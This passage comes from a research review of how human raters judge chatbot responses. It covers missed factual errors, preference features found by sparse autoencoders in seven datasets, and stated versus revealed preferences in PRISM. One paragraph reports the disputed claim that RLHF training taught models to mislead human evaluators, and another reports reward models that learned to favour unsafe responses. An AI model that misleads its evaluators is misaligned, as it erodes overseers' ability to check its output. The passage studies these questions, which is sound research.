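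Three non-expert raters judged every pair. They declared a tie in 18% of judgments and chose the more accurate response in 77% of the rest, so they were right in 63% of all judgments and wrong in 19%. If raters who missed the errors were equally likely to pick either response, about another 19% of judgments were right by luck. That leaves about 44% in which the rater noticed an error.

This estimate assumes that a rater who noticed an error always chose the other response. That assumption is more reasonable here than in ordinary preference data because the two responses came from the same model and were similar in style and quality. Even a rater who gave accuracy little weight should usually have rejected the response with the error.

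*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had a practical reason to care whether a chatbot's answers were right. The researchers built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 learners had an online textbook, search engines, and a button for reporting problems, with a small bonus for using it, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

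Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them, but their results on practice problems suggest that many believed what they read. Those who saw errors solved 25% to 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% in the group that saw none. Many checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help beginners much. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted it less caught more of its mistakes.

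For *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a later experiment that varied the chatbot's style. A less wordy chatbot made errors of logic easier to detect, although learners didn't consult other sources any more often. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, which fits Hosking and colleagues' results on assertiveness. But learners can't use constant uncertainty to identify which answers to doubt, and its effects on learning were mixed.

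### Time, expertise and access to search

More time for each claim helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked 475 people to check single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, using online research. The raters averaged 25 sentences an hour, or almost two and a half minutes each, and matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. This figure covers both true and false sentences, so it isn't the share of errors they caught. Few projects could check every response even this thoroughly, since a pair of ten-sentence responses would take one rater about 48 minutes.

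Taking the majority verdict, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised accuracy only to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Raters evidently tend to get the same sentences wrong, so majority voting, and filtering for agreement as HelpSteer2 did, can leave the hardest errors in place.

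Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker, which was right 87.7% of the time. On the sentences where its confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Having people check those sentences and the AI check the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but adding the AI's verdicts and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice.

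Raters miss more errors under very short time limits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). People without a time limit had established the right answers. The readers accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, close to the 50% expected from guessing by coin toss. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict, so indifference is an unlikely explanation.

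Wen and colleagues' better-known claim, that training on human feedback made the wrong answers more convincing and raised acceptance to 65–70%, is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the training setup and no support for the claim when they corrected one of the experiments. The 41–47% figures come from models before that training, so the bugs should not affect them.

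People also miss errors when all the evidence is in front of them. Annotators had compared summaries with their source texts for the *DeFacto* dataset. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked these annotations by having a language model suggest further errors, which people then reviewed. Of 500 summaries labelled as consistent with their sources, 128 contained factual inconsistencies. The total number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the earlier annotations had missed at least 24%. The reviewers needed no outside knowledge to recognise the errors once the model had pointed them out.

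Experts miss errors too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists assessing answers about research papers overlooked invented citations. The researchers suspect that some didn't know language models invent references, and that checking each one took too long. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated density and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and missed factual errors.

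*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who were rating teaching videos with help from AI assessments, some of which contained planted errors. The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 with the faulty assessments and 3.85 with the correct ones. A randomly chosen faulty assessment got a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one 77% of the time. That is much better than chance, but the experts still failed to distinguish many errors from sound judgments.

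### From noticing to choosing

There is less evidence on what people do once they notice an error. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) gave some participants web search results alongside a language model's answers. The search results helped people detect false statements, and those who learned that the answers were inaccurate rated the system lower. This is consistent with people caring about errors but usually missing them. However, the search results also gave participants more to read, and the researchers acknowledge that this effort may have contributed to the lower ratings.

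The experts in *EduPanel* seldom changed their own ratings, even when they seemed to recognise that the AI was wrong. They were rating the videos rather than the AI, so an expert who spotted a bad AI assessment of a video had a good reason to keep her own rating. The unchanged ratings therefore don't show that the experts noticed errors and gave them no weight.

The weight also depends on the kind of error. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) reports how people rated descriptions with planted mistakes. They scored descriptions with the wrong gender about 28 points lower than those with the wrong type of object, and descriptions with the wrong colour about 21 points lower, where the baseline score was 53. A single weight for "errors" would average over these differences. Chatbot answers probably show similar differences, where a wrong dose matters more than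 a wrong publication year.

Regressions on past choices cover real users, ordinary questions and all the other attributes that compete with correctness. Experiments can establish what is wrong with a response and change one condition at a time, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and participants know they should be looking for them. Someone paid to find errors will presumably find more than someone casually comparing two answers, so ordinary raters probably notice even fewer than the participants do.

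People miss a large share of errors even when they are told to look for them, have money at stake or can use a search engine, and a confident tone seems to make them miss more. A low weight on errors in preference data is therefore poor evidence that people don't mind being misinformed, since they may not have noticed the errors.

These experiments do not rule out that weighting plays a part, because none of them recorded both whether a rater noticed an error and which of two responses she then chose. A direct test would plant an error in the longer, friendlier response of each pair and tell a random half of the raters about it. If the informed raters nearly always chose the correct response, better fact-checking would fix most of the problem. Any who still preferred the response with the error would show how much accuracy they will give up for length and friendliness.

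## Attributes discovered from the preference data

A regression can only estimate weights for attributes that researchers list in advance. Sharma and colleagues' list has no attribute for length, and Li and colleagues' has none for whether a response attempts the task, so any effect of either went into the weights of related attributes. Few researchers would think to list whether a response mentions environmental sustainability, yet this was one of the strongest predictors of raters' choices in one dataset.

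Discovery methods first look for differences that recur across many pairs of responses, then name them. Movva and colleagues did this for seven preference datasets, the broadest comparison so far.

### From text to named features

Movva and colleagues first used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They obtained 1,536 numbers for each response and subtracted response B's numbers from response A's. This largely cancels out whatever the two responses share, such as their topic. The result represents how they differ, but none of its 1,536 numbers has a readable meaning by itself.

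To get readable differences, they trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that compresses its input into a few active features and then rebuilds the input from them. Leaving out constants, it computes

z = S(W · e) and ê = V · z

where e is the embedding difference, W and V are tables of learned numbers, and z holds the values of 32 features. The step S sets all but the largest values to zero, so that about four features per pair stay active on average. Training adjusts W and V until the rebuilt difference ê is as close as possible to e. With so few active features to work with, the network does best if each one stands for a difference that many pairs have in common. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

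For the pair of answers about boiled eggs, the active features might be extra tips, a friendly opening and a longer explanation, with nearly all the others at zero. The network gets no information about which response the rater chose, so the features describe the responses, not the raters' tastes. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset. Using more than 32 features mostly produced near-duplicates and hardly improved predictions.

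Movva and colleagues next described each feature in words. They showed GPT-5 five pairs with very high values of a feature, asked what distinguished the responses, and repeated this with other pairs to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then applied each description to 300 new pairs, marking which response fitted it better. They kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if the correlation wasn't statistically significant. This left between 16 and 31 features per dataset.

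This filter is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues report that most descriptions fit much better, but they warn that a short phrase rarely captures a whole feature. They recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying examples.

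Only then do raters' choices come in, through a separate logistic regression for each feature that also includes the difference in length.

### The change in win rate

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. They take the pairs in which a feature is active and estimate how much more often response A wins when it has more of the feature than when it has less, for the same difference in length:

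Change in win rate = average of [σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ)]

Here β is the effect of A having more of the feature instead of less, ℓ is the difference in word count, γ is the weight of length, and α is a constant.

The strongest effect in Chatbot Arena is for refusing the user's request, at −31 percentage points. This figure is the difference between two win rates. When one response refuses and another of the same length doesn't, the refusal wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response about 65.5%. On this scale, Sharma and colleagues' largest effect, from 50% to 56%, would be about +12 points, and Li and colleagues' 62.9% for fewer severe errors would be about +26.

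However, those two studies controlled for the other listed attributes, while Movva and colleagues controlled only for length. The effects of features that occur together therefore overlap and can't be added together.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the features together predict raters' choices. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which raters preferred A than to one in which they preferred B. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. Movva and colleagues calculate that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, with only about four features active in each pair.

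The share is 93% in Chatbot Arena, 77% in PRISM, and only 30% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues suggest that simple rules may explain some datasets less well than others. But on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Sharma and colleagues' two dozen labels, which GPT-4 assigned after reading the full responses, did about as well as a large reward model. The 30% may therefore reflect what embedding differences miss more than any special complexity in those raters' preferences.

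Embedding differences probably miss factual errors. An embedding model represents "eggs keep for one week" and "eggs keep for two weeks" almost identically. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. So if correctness doesn't appear among the discovered features, that is almost no evidence about whether raters care about it.

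Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 of the features that predicted choices in five of the datasets. By their median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding preferences. The features also matched the written reasons given by one dataset's raters more often than chance.

### Seven datasets and what they can measure

Besides Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the analysis covers four datasets. In PRISM, a diverse group of about 1,400 people discussed values and controversial topics with 21 language models. The Reddit dataset contains comments written by people and uses upvotes as choices. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture is used to train open language models. The table shows the largest effect in each direction, in percentage points.

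| Dataset | Features described | Significant effects | Largest positive effect | Largest negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | Headings, lists and bold text, +19 | Refuses the request, −31 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Concrete, practical suggestions, +36 | Prose instead of lists, −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Neutral tone without profanity, +14 | Engages with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
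| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement, +44 | Answers only "yes", −32 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Concise, direct advice, +31 | Brief reply without substance, −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Reflective essay instead of a direct answer, +10 | Fulfils a harmful request, −34 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | Coherent, fluent language, +43 | Short, minimal reply, −34 |

Community Alignment has by far the largest number of statistically significant effects, but it is the largest dataset, which makes small effects easier to detect. A large effect may apply to only a few pairs. For example, only 3% of pairs in PRISM differ in whether a response just says "yes".

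The features also show which preferences a dataset can measure. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. However, the responses in PRISM differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question, while those in Community Alignment differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury, tradition or community activities.

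Movva and colleagues trace this difference to how the responses were made. PRISM's responses came from many models, while Community Alignment's came from prompting one model for four responses with diverse values. PRISM's data therefore can't show much about whether its raters prefer traditional or unconventional advice, and recruiting more raters wouldn't change that. Since this analysis needs only the responses, developers could run it before paying anyone to choose between them.

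### Preferences that change sign

Raters in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF preferred responses that didn't fulfil harmful requests, while Chatbot Arena users voted against refusals. To compare datasets more systematically, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same general features. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. Reddit users liked critical responses that stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment raters disliked them.

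These reversals could occur even if the groups of raters had similar tastes. The same person might like a joke in a casual Reddit thread but find it out of place in a discussion of abortion. The regressions control only for length, so informality could also accompany something else that Chatbot Arena's users liked, such as a willingness to do what they asked. In either case, the reversals are a problem for the many developers who train one reward model on several datasets, because opposite preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably.

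### When an irrelevant topic looks like a value judgment

In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues doubt that this shows the raters were hostile or indifferent to environmental concerns, partly because 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

The printed examples are better evidence. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response told them to rent or buy second-hand to be eco-friendly. Another wanted to build their first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Even a committed environmentalist might choose the other response in either case, because it answered the question.

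Other features in the same dataset support this reading. Responses did better when they didn't emphasize community ties (+20), technological solutions (+19) or economic framing (+14), and worse when they offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25). The raters probably didn't object to all of these things. The model that wrote the responses had instructions to express diverse values, and it seems to have inserted themes users hadn't asked about.

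As with agreement and sycophancy, a regression would need an interaction to distinguish a dislike of sustainability from a dislike of digressions. Here the interaction would be between the topic and its relevance. A reward model might also fail to distinguish them, and Movva and colleagues warn that it could learn to penalise sustainability even in answers to questions about the environment.

### Relabelling the choices against refusals

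In the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response typically declined a toxic or sexual request and the other fulfilled it, and users almost always chose the second. Users' preference for sexually explicit content wasn't just a dislike of refusals. Avoiding sexual descriptions had an effect of −14 points, which didn't change when Movva and colleagues left out every pair that contained an explicit refusal. They also used the refusal feature to test whether their features matter in training.

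They then reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained reward models on the original and altered data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on mathematics, instruction following and the other categories changed by less than the margin of error.

The original 8.9% is far below chance, so the first reward model had learned to favour unsafe responses. The improvement is good evidence that the feature identifies the votes that caused this, which a correlation alone could not establish. However, the model trained on the relabelled data still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing votes also replaces the users' preferences with the developer's. A user who asks for an explicit story and votes for the response that provides it has made no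 mistake, so the case for relabelling depends on what the model should do rather than what the user wanted.

The same votes affect model rankings. After relabelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, enough to raise its chance of beating an evenly matched opponent from 50% to about 66%. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

### Asking a language model for the reasons

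Researchers can also have a language model read the pairs and propose reasons for the choices, rather than extracting numerical features and describing them afterwards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives a model each pair with the recorded choice and collects rules that might explain it, such as preferring the more polite response. It merges similar rules, has a model apply each one across the dataset, and keeps those that best reproduce the raters' choices. One rule favours neutrality over information. Where it applies, it matches 58.0% of choices in PRISM but 40.8% in Chatbot Arena, so this preference also reverses between datasets.

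Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. They grouped its 4,469 distinct explanations into categories and kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the data. GPT-4o cited clarity for 48% of choices, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%. They report that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of preference variation, but this figure is the share of GPT-4o's distinct explanations that fit into the categories. It doesn't measure how many choices the categories can predict. Similarly, the percentages for clarity, thoroughness and accuracy show how often GPT-4o gave each reason, not how much weight each attribute had.

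In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) estimated weights for concepts found in preference data. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed the concepts from batches of response pairs in eight domains, including travel, law, food and software, and then labelled the pairs. In their regression, each concept's weight is the sum of a part shared by all domains and a part specific to one domain. The regression predicted about 66% of human choices, as many as the best LLM judge they tested.

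Clarity, authority and confidence had substantial shared weights for people. Accuracy and factuality had none, though both ranked among GPT-4o's top concepts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that ordinary readers favour responses that sound expert because they can't check the content, which fits the experiments on unnoticed errors. But their regression sets small weights to exactly zero, and some of accuracy's weight could have gone to overlapping concepts on the list, such as expertise and depth of knowledge.

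Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which embedding differences vary most, without using a language model's explanations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied it to 550,000 pairs. One direction picked the preferred response in 96.4% of test pairs about humour, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward model with a single score. They chose this direction as the best of 100 on the same test pairs, which inflates its accuracy, but not by enough to explain such a large gap. The method doesn't name the preferences it separates, and they didn't examine each direction to see what it represents.

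Naming the attributes is also useful if people can then correct the inferred preferences. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let participants edit the preferences that a model had inferred from their choices about moral dilemmas and films, and the edits improved the model's predictions.

### Where people and LLM judges differ

Li and colleagues compared people with GPT-4-Turbo on a fixed list of attributes. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) made a similar comparison in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, but used discovered features and newer judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). They trained one autoencoder on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and 18 of its 32 features received usable descriptions. The judges agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with one another on about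 82%.

GPT-5.1 and Claude disagreed with people partly over refusals. The change in win rate for fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests was about six points lower with the two models as judges than with people. The models also favoured responses built on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Framing a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience, instead of emotions and empathy, lowered a response's win rate with both models and with people, but by at least seven points less with people.

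The result for concreteness is the most convincing because the effect is positive for all three judges and negative for people. Differences in effect size are harder to interpret because a judge that chooses partly by position will show smaller effects for everything else. Claude chose the second response in 61% of pairs, although the order was random.

Wedgwood and colleagues report larger differences for legal advice on Reddit, where GPT-5.1 was more cautious than users about lawsuits, surveillance technology and other forms of self-help. On these pairs and a set about academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The low agreement may reflect a real difference between what users upvote and what GPT-5.1 prefers, or an error in how the choices were coded. In Calderon and colleagues' data, most of which also came from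 Reddit, LLM judges agreed with the recorded preferences more than 60% of the time on average. The 30% figure needs to be explained before anyone relies on the legal findings.

The discovered features also leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. All 32 together, including the 14 without a usable description, predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUC of 0.61, while features from networks trained directly on the choices reached 0.81. The 32 features therefore improved on chance (0.5) by only about a third as much. The networks that predicted better were harder to interpret, yielding at most six interpretable features out of 32.

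One likely reason for the gap is that those networks also received the prompt, so they could weight the same feature differently for different requests. Movva and colleagues had found that adding the prompt didn't consistently improve predictions of human choices, but they used a linear model, which can do little to change a feature's weight from one prompt to the next.

### Do different methods find the same attributes?

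Several methods have yielded the same broad preferences for Chatbot Arena. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested a curated list of traits, drawn partly from earlier automatic discovery. They found that users most favoured structured formatting and verbosity, and disfavoured refusals, an avoidant tone and admissions of uncertainty. Movva and colleagues likewise found that users preferred formatting and disliked refusals and cautious, noncommittal framing.

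Some of the numbers also agree, although the two studies use different scales. *Feedback Forensics* defines a trait's "strength" as its agreement with raters' choices beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. The agreement term is equivalent to a change in win rate without the control for length. Movva and colleagues' refusal feature has an effect of −0.31 and is active in 16% of pairs, which gives a strength of −0.05, the same value that *Feedback Forensics* reports. Their formatting feature has a strength of 0.19 × 0.45, or 0.09, about half of the 0.17 in *Feedback Forensics*. Controlling for length probably explains some of this difference, since formatted responses tend to be longer.

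The calculation also explains why refusals have the largest effect in one study but one of the smaller effects in the other. Users strongly disliked refusals, but most pairs didn't contain one.

The methods' results differ most on correctness. It has the third-highest strength in *Feedback Forensics*, at 0.11, and GPT-4o cited accuracy for 29% of choices, but Calderon and colleagues' regression gave it no weight and the autoencoders didn't find it. The studies measured different things. *Feedback Forensics* measures each trait on its own, so correct responses may score well partly because they are better in other ways. GPT-4o's reasons were guesses generated after it was told which response won. Calderon and colleagues' regression measures what accuracy adds beyond related concepts, and the autoencoders were unlikely to detect it.

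Methods also differ in how specific their attributes are. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared texts from different models and found that autoencoders picked out narrow features, such as asking clarifying questions, while language models proposed broad ones, such as flawed reasoning. Movva and colleagues saw the same contrast with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which produced rules about answering creatively and clearly but missed the preference for unsafe responses in Chatbot Arena.

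Movva and colleagues also compared the ten leading attributes from each method in each of five datasets. When they fitted each method's attributes separately, 43 of the autoencoders' 50 and 28 of the rules' 50 had significant effects. When they put both sets in one regression, 34 of the autoencoders' attributes and 21 of the rules' were significant, so neither method had found everything. The autoencoder method is their own, and the rules did better in PKU-SafeRLHF, by eight significant attributes to four.

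Even a single method may not return the same list twice. Jiang and colleagues planted unusual correlations in a collection of 1,000 texts, and a language model found them in some orderings of the texts but not in others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders from different random starting points, and in one case two of them shared only 30% of their features. Those autoencoders had about 131,000 features each, and one with 32 may be much more stable. Still, researchers should check that a feature reappears when training is repeated before they treat it as a fact about raters.

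## What raters say they want and why they say they chose

The attribute weights so far were estimated from raters' behaviour. Researchers can also ask raters, who might say how important accuracy is to them in general, explain why they picked one response over another, or comment that the answers were too long. If these reports matched the estimated weights, developers could skip much of the statistical analysis.

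PRISM is well suited to checking this because the people who rated the responses also gave all of these reports. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Before talking to a chatbot, participants used sliders to show how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Most then held about six conversations. Up to four of 21 models from 2023 answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100.

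After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite first answer performed on the same attributes, and how important each attribute was in choosing it. They also wrote a comment on the whole conversation. Unlike HelpSteer2's raters, they had no guidelines on what makes a response good.

Kirk and colleagues found that people's performance ratings correlated strongly with the reasons they gave for their choices, but both correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated at the start. The weak correlation could mean that people don't know what they want, or it could come from how researchers measure the attributes. Chen and colleagues tested the second explanation.

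### Weights within one conversation

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 first answers, rated by 1,396 participants, and compared each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. If a participant rated four answers 80, 60, 50 and 30, the analysis uses their differences from the average of 55, which are +25, +5, −5 and −25. This removes anything that affects all four ratings equally, such as a generous rater or a dull question. A regression then relates these differences to features of the text, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

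Twelve text features were computed without looking at the ratings. Seven were meant to measure the seven survey attributes. Each weight in the table is the difference in rating points per standard deviation of that feature, with the other features held equal.

| Attribute in the survey | Mean importance (0 to 100) | Text feature meant to match it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
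| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Few defects, such as cut-off sentences | +1.58 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Caution markers, such as "be careful" | +0.05 |
| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | +0.65 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the participant's self-description | +0.83 |

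The other five features had no counterpart in the survey. One of them, length, had the largest weight of all twelve, at 5.56 points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI" subtracted 2.14. Positive sentiment (0.19) and phrases that validate the user, such as "great question" (0.09), made almost no difference.

These weights are small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answer in a conversation. The model's identity and the screen position explain 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raises this to 25.6%. The features may matter somewhat more than this increase indicates, because when a model always writes long answers, part of the effect of length is counted as an effect of the model's identity.

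The weight on length also comes from a narrow range of lengths. Kirk and colleagues told the models to use at most 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings, and the median answer had 57. Participants who liked 70 words better than 40 wouldn't necessarily like 700 better than 400. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the weight on length was only 1.84, but those answers differ less from each other, and so do their ratings.

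### Stated priorities and two ways of measuring an attribute

If stated priorities guide ratings, participants who say they care more about factuality should give it more weight when they rate responses. Chen and colleagues therefore let each attribute's weight depend on how important the participant had said it was. Many people rate nearly everything as important, so the researchers used relative priorities. They calculated these by taking each slider's distance from the participant's average and dividing it by the spread of that participant's seven sliders.

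They then measured the attributes in different ways, first with the text features in the table. By that measure, the false statement "Eggs keep for 14 days, according to Dr Smith of Ohio" is more factual than "Eggs keep for about a week", because it has a number and more capitalised words.

Chen and colleagues also use a measure they call an aggregate attribute profile, which relies on other people's perceptions. Suppose participants who chose one model's answers rated them 85 on average for being factual and informative, while those who chose a second model's answers rated them 75. The first model then has the higher factuality profile, and every answer it writes gets that same score. Chen and colleagues built the profiles from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so no participant's own perceptions contributed to the score used to explain their ratings.

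The table shows how many rating points higher an attribute's weight was when a participant's relative priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

| Attribute | Measured by text feature | Measured by model profile |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Well written and coherent | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Several viewpoints | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safe | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Factual and informative | −0.36 | 0.71 |
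| Creative and inspiring | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reflects my values | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.85 |

On average, stated priorities did not predict the weights on the text features at all (standard error 0.09). But people who prioritised an attribute did prefer models that others perceived as strong on it (standard error 0.23). A researcher who looked only at the text features would have concluded that people's stated priorities are unrelated to their preferences.

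Participants evidently responded to something specific to the attribute they had named, and not only to a model's general quality. The two are hard to separate because the profiles are highly correlated across the 21 models, at 0.92 on average. If people find a model factual, they usually also find it helpful and well written. Chen and colleagues therefore paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, such as safety with creativity. The mean effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of statistical model. Priorities also still predicted ratings after the researchers removed the models' general quality from the profiles.

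The near-zero result for "reflects my values" is less surprising given that the profile averages other people's views of whether a model reflects *their* values. A high score gives a participant with different values no reason to like the model. For this attribute, the profile may be as poor a measure as the text feature.

The text features were mostly poor measures of what people perceived. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer (a standardised association of 0.01). Length was more closely related, at 0.09, and longer answers also seemed to cover more viewpoints. Combining all twelve features to fit people's perceptions, an approach inspired by the lens model, gave a mean effect of 0.33. This lies between the other two results but isn't clearly distinguishable from either.

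Poor measurement is therefore a good explanation for the zero, but it is probably not the only reason the profiles did better, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A profile averages many people's judgments, which removes noise that remains in a score for a single answer. The profiles also describe only answers that somebody chose as best.

Even the positive result is of little use for predicting what someone will choose. A model that didn't take into account who the participant was ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding stated priorities lowered this by 0.23 percentage points when the attributes were text features and raised it by 0.02 points when they were profiles.

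*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and had them compare chatbots without knowing which was which. Some participants got a chatbot whose instructions described only their demographics. For others, the instructions also included a summary of their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. Participants favoured personalisation methods that ask for their preferences over methods that infer them from demographics or chat history, yet adding the summary made very little difference. Either their preferences had changed in two years, or the chatbot used the summary poorly, or the summary contained little that would change an answer.

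### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants' free comments were more informative about length. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests for shorter or longer answers, such as "too wordy" or "needs more detail". The rules detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. For each participant, they subtracted the share of conversations with a request for longer answers from the share with a request for shorter ones, leaving out the conversation whose ratings they were trying to explain.

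The weight on length fell by 6.16 points as this net share rose from 0 to 1. Someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length a weight near zero, instead of the usual 5.56. That is an extrapolation, because hardly anyone complained that often. A one-standard-deviation difference in the net share corresponded to a difference of only 0.78 in the weight. The relationship also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, with a coefficient of −3.50. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably predict the weight on length.

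The result shows that people can report a preference about length that is reflected in their later ratings. It doesn't show that they know their concrete tastes better than their abstract ones, because none of the sliders covered length. A slider for "gives short answers" might have predicted the weight on length as well as the comments did. The participants who commented had also just read several answers, whereas participants set the sliders before any conversation.

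The rules were crude. An independent coder found that about a quarter of what the rules flagged as a request was not one, and that the rules missed roughly four in five real requests. Such errors would usually weaken the relationship, but Chen and colleagues say they can't be sure whether the errors weakened or strengthened it here.

Oddly, requests made in a conversation had no detectable relationship with the weight on length in that same conversation. This may be because the comments covered the whole conversation, while the analysis used only ratings of the first answers. A participant could choose the longest first answer and then tire of the long ones that followed.

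Adding the comments to the prediction model improved its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, which was more than adding the sliders did but too little to matter in practice.

### Reasons for a single choice

Participants' stated reasons for their choices closely followed how they perceived the answers. When someone rated her favourite answer one standard deviation higher on an attribute than she usually did, her rating of that attribute as a reason for her choice rose by 0.55 standard deviations. The stated reason was only weakly associated with the matching text feature (0.03) and with length (0.045), and both associations shrank further once Chen and colleagues accounted for perceptions.

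The reasons were also specific. Raters who found an answer creative tended to give creativity as a reason for their choice, but finding it creative had little to do with whether they gave factuality as a reason. Under a halo effect, they would have given all the reasons more often.

However, participants answered both sets of questions at the end of the conversation, and the two sets were worded almost identically. Someone who has just rated "This response was well-written" highly will find it natural to agree that she chose it because it was well written. The safety ratings suggest that participants weren't simply repeating themselves. They gave their chosen answers an average of 85 for being safe, the highest of any attribute, but only 72 for safety as a reason for choosing them.

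A more basic problem with these reasons is that participants rated only the chosen answer's performance. Good writing had one of the highest average scores as a reason, at 82.6, but it can't explain why one answer won if all four were well written. Some participants may have been describing the winner's strengths rather than its advantages over the others.

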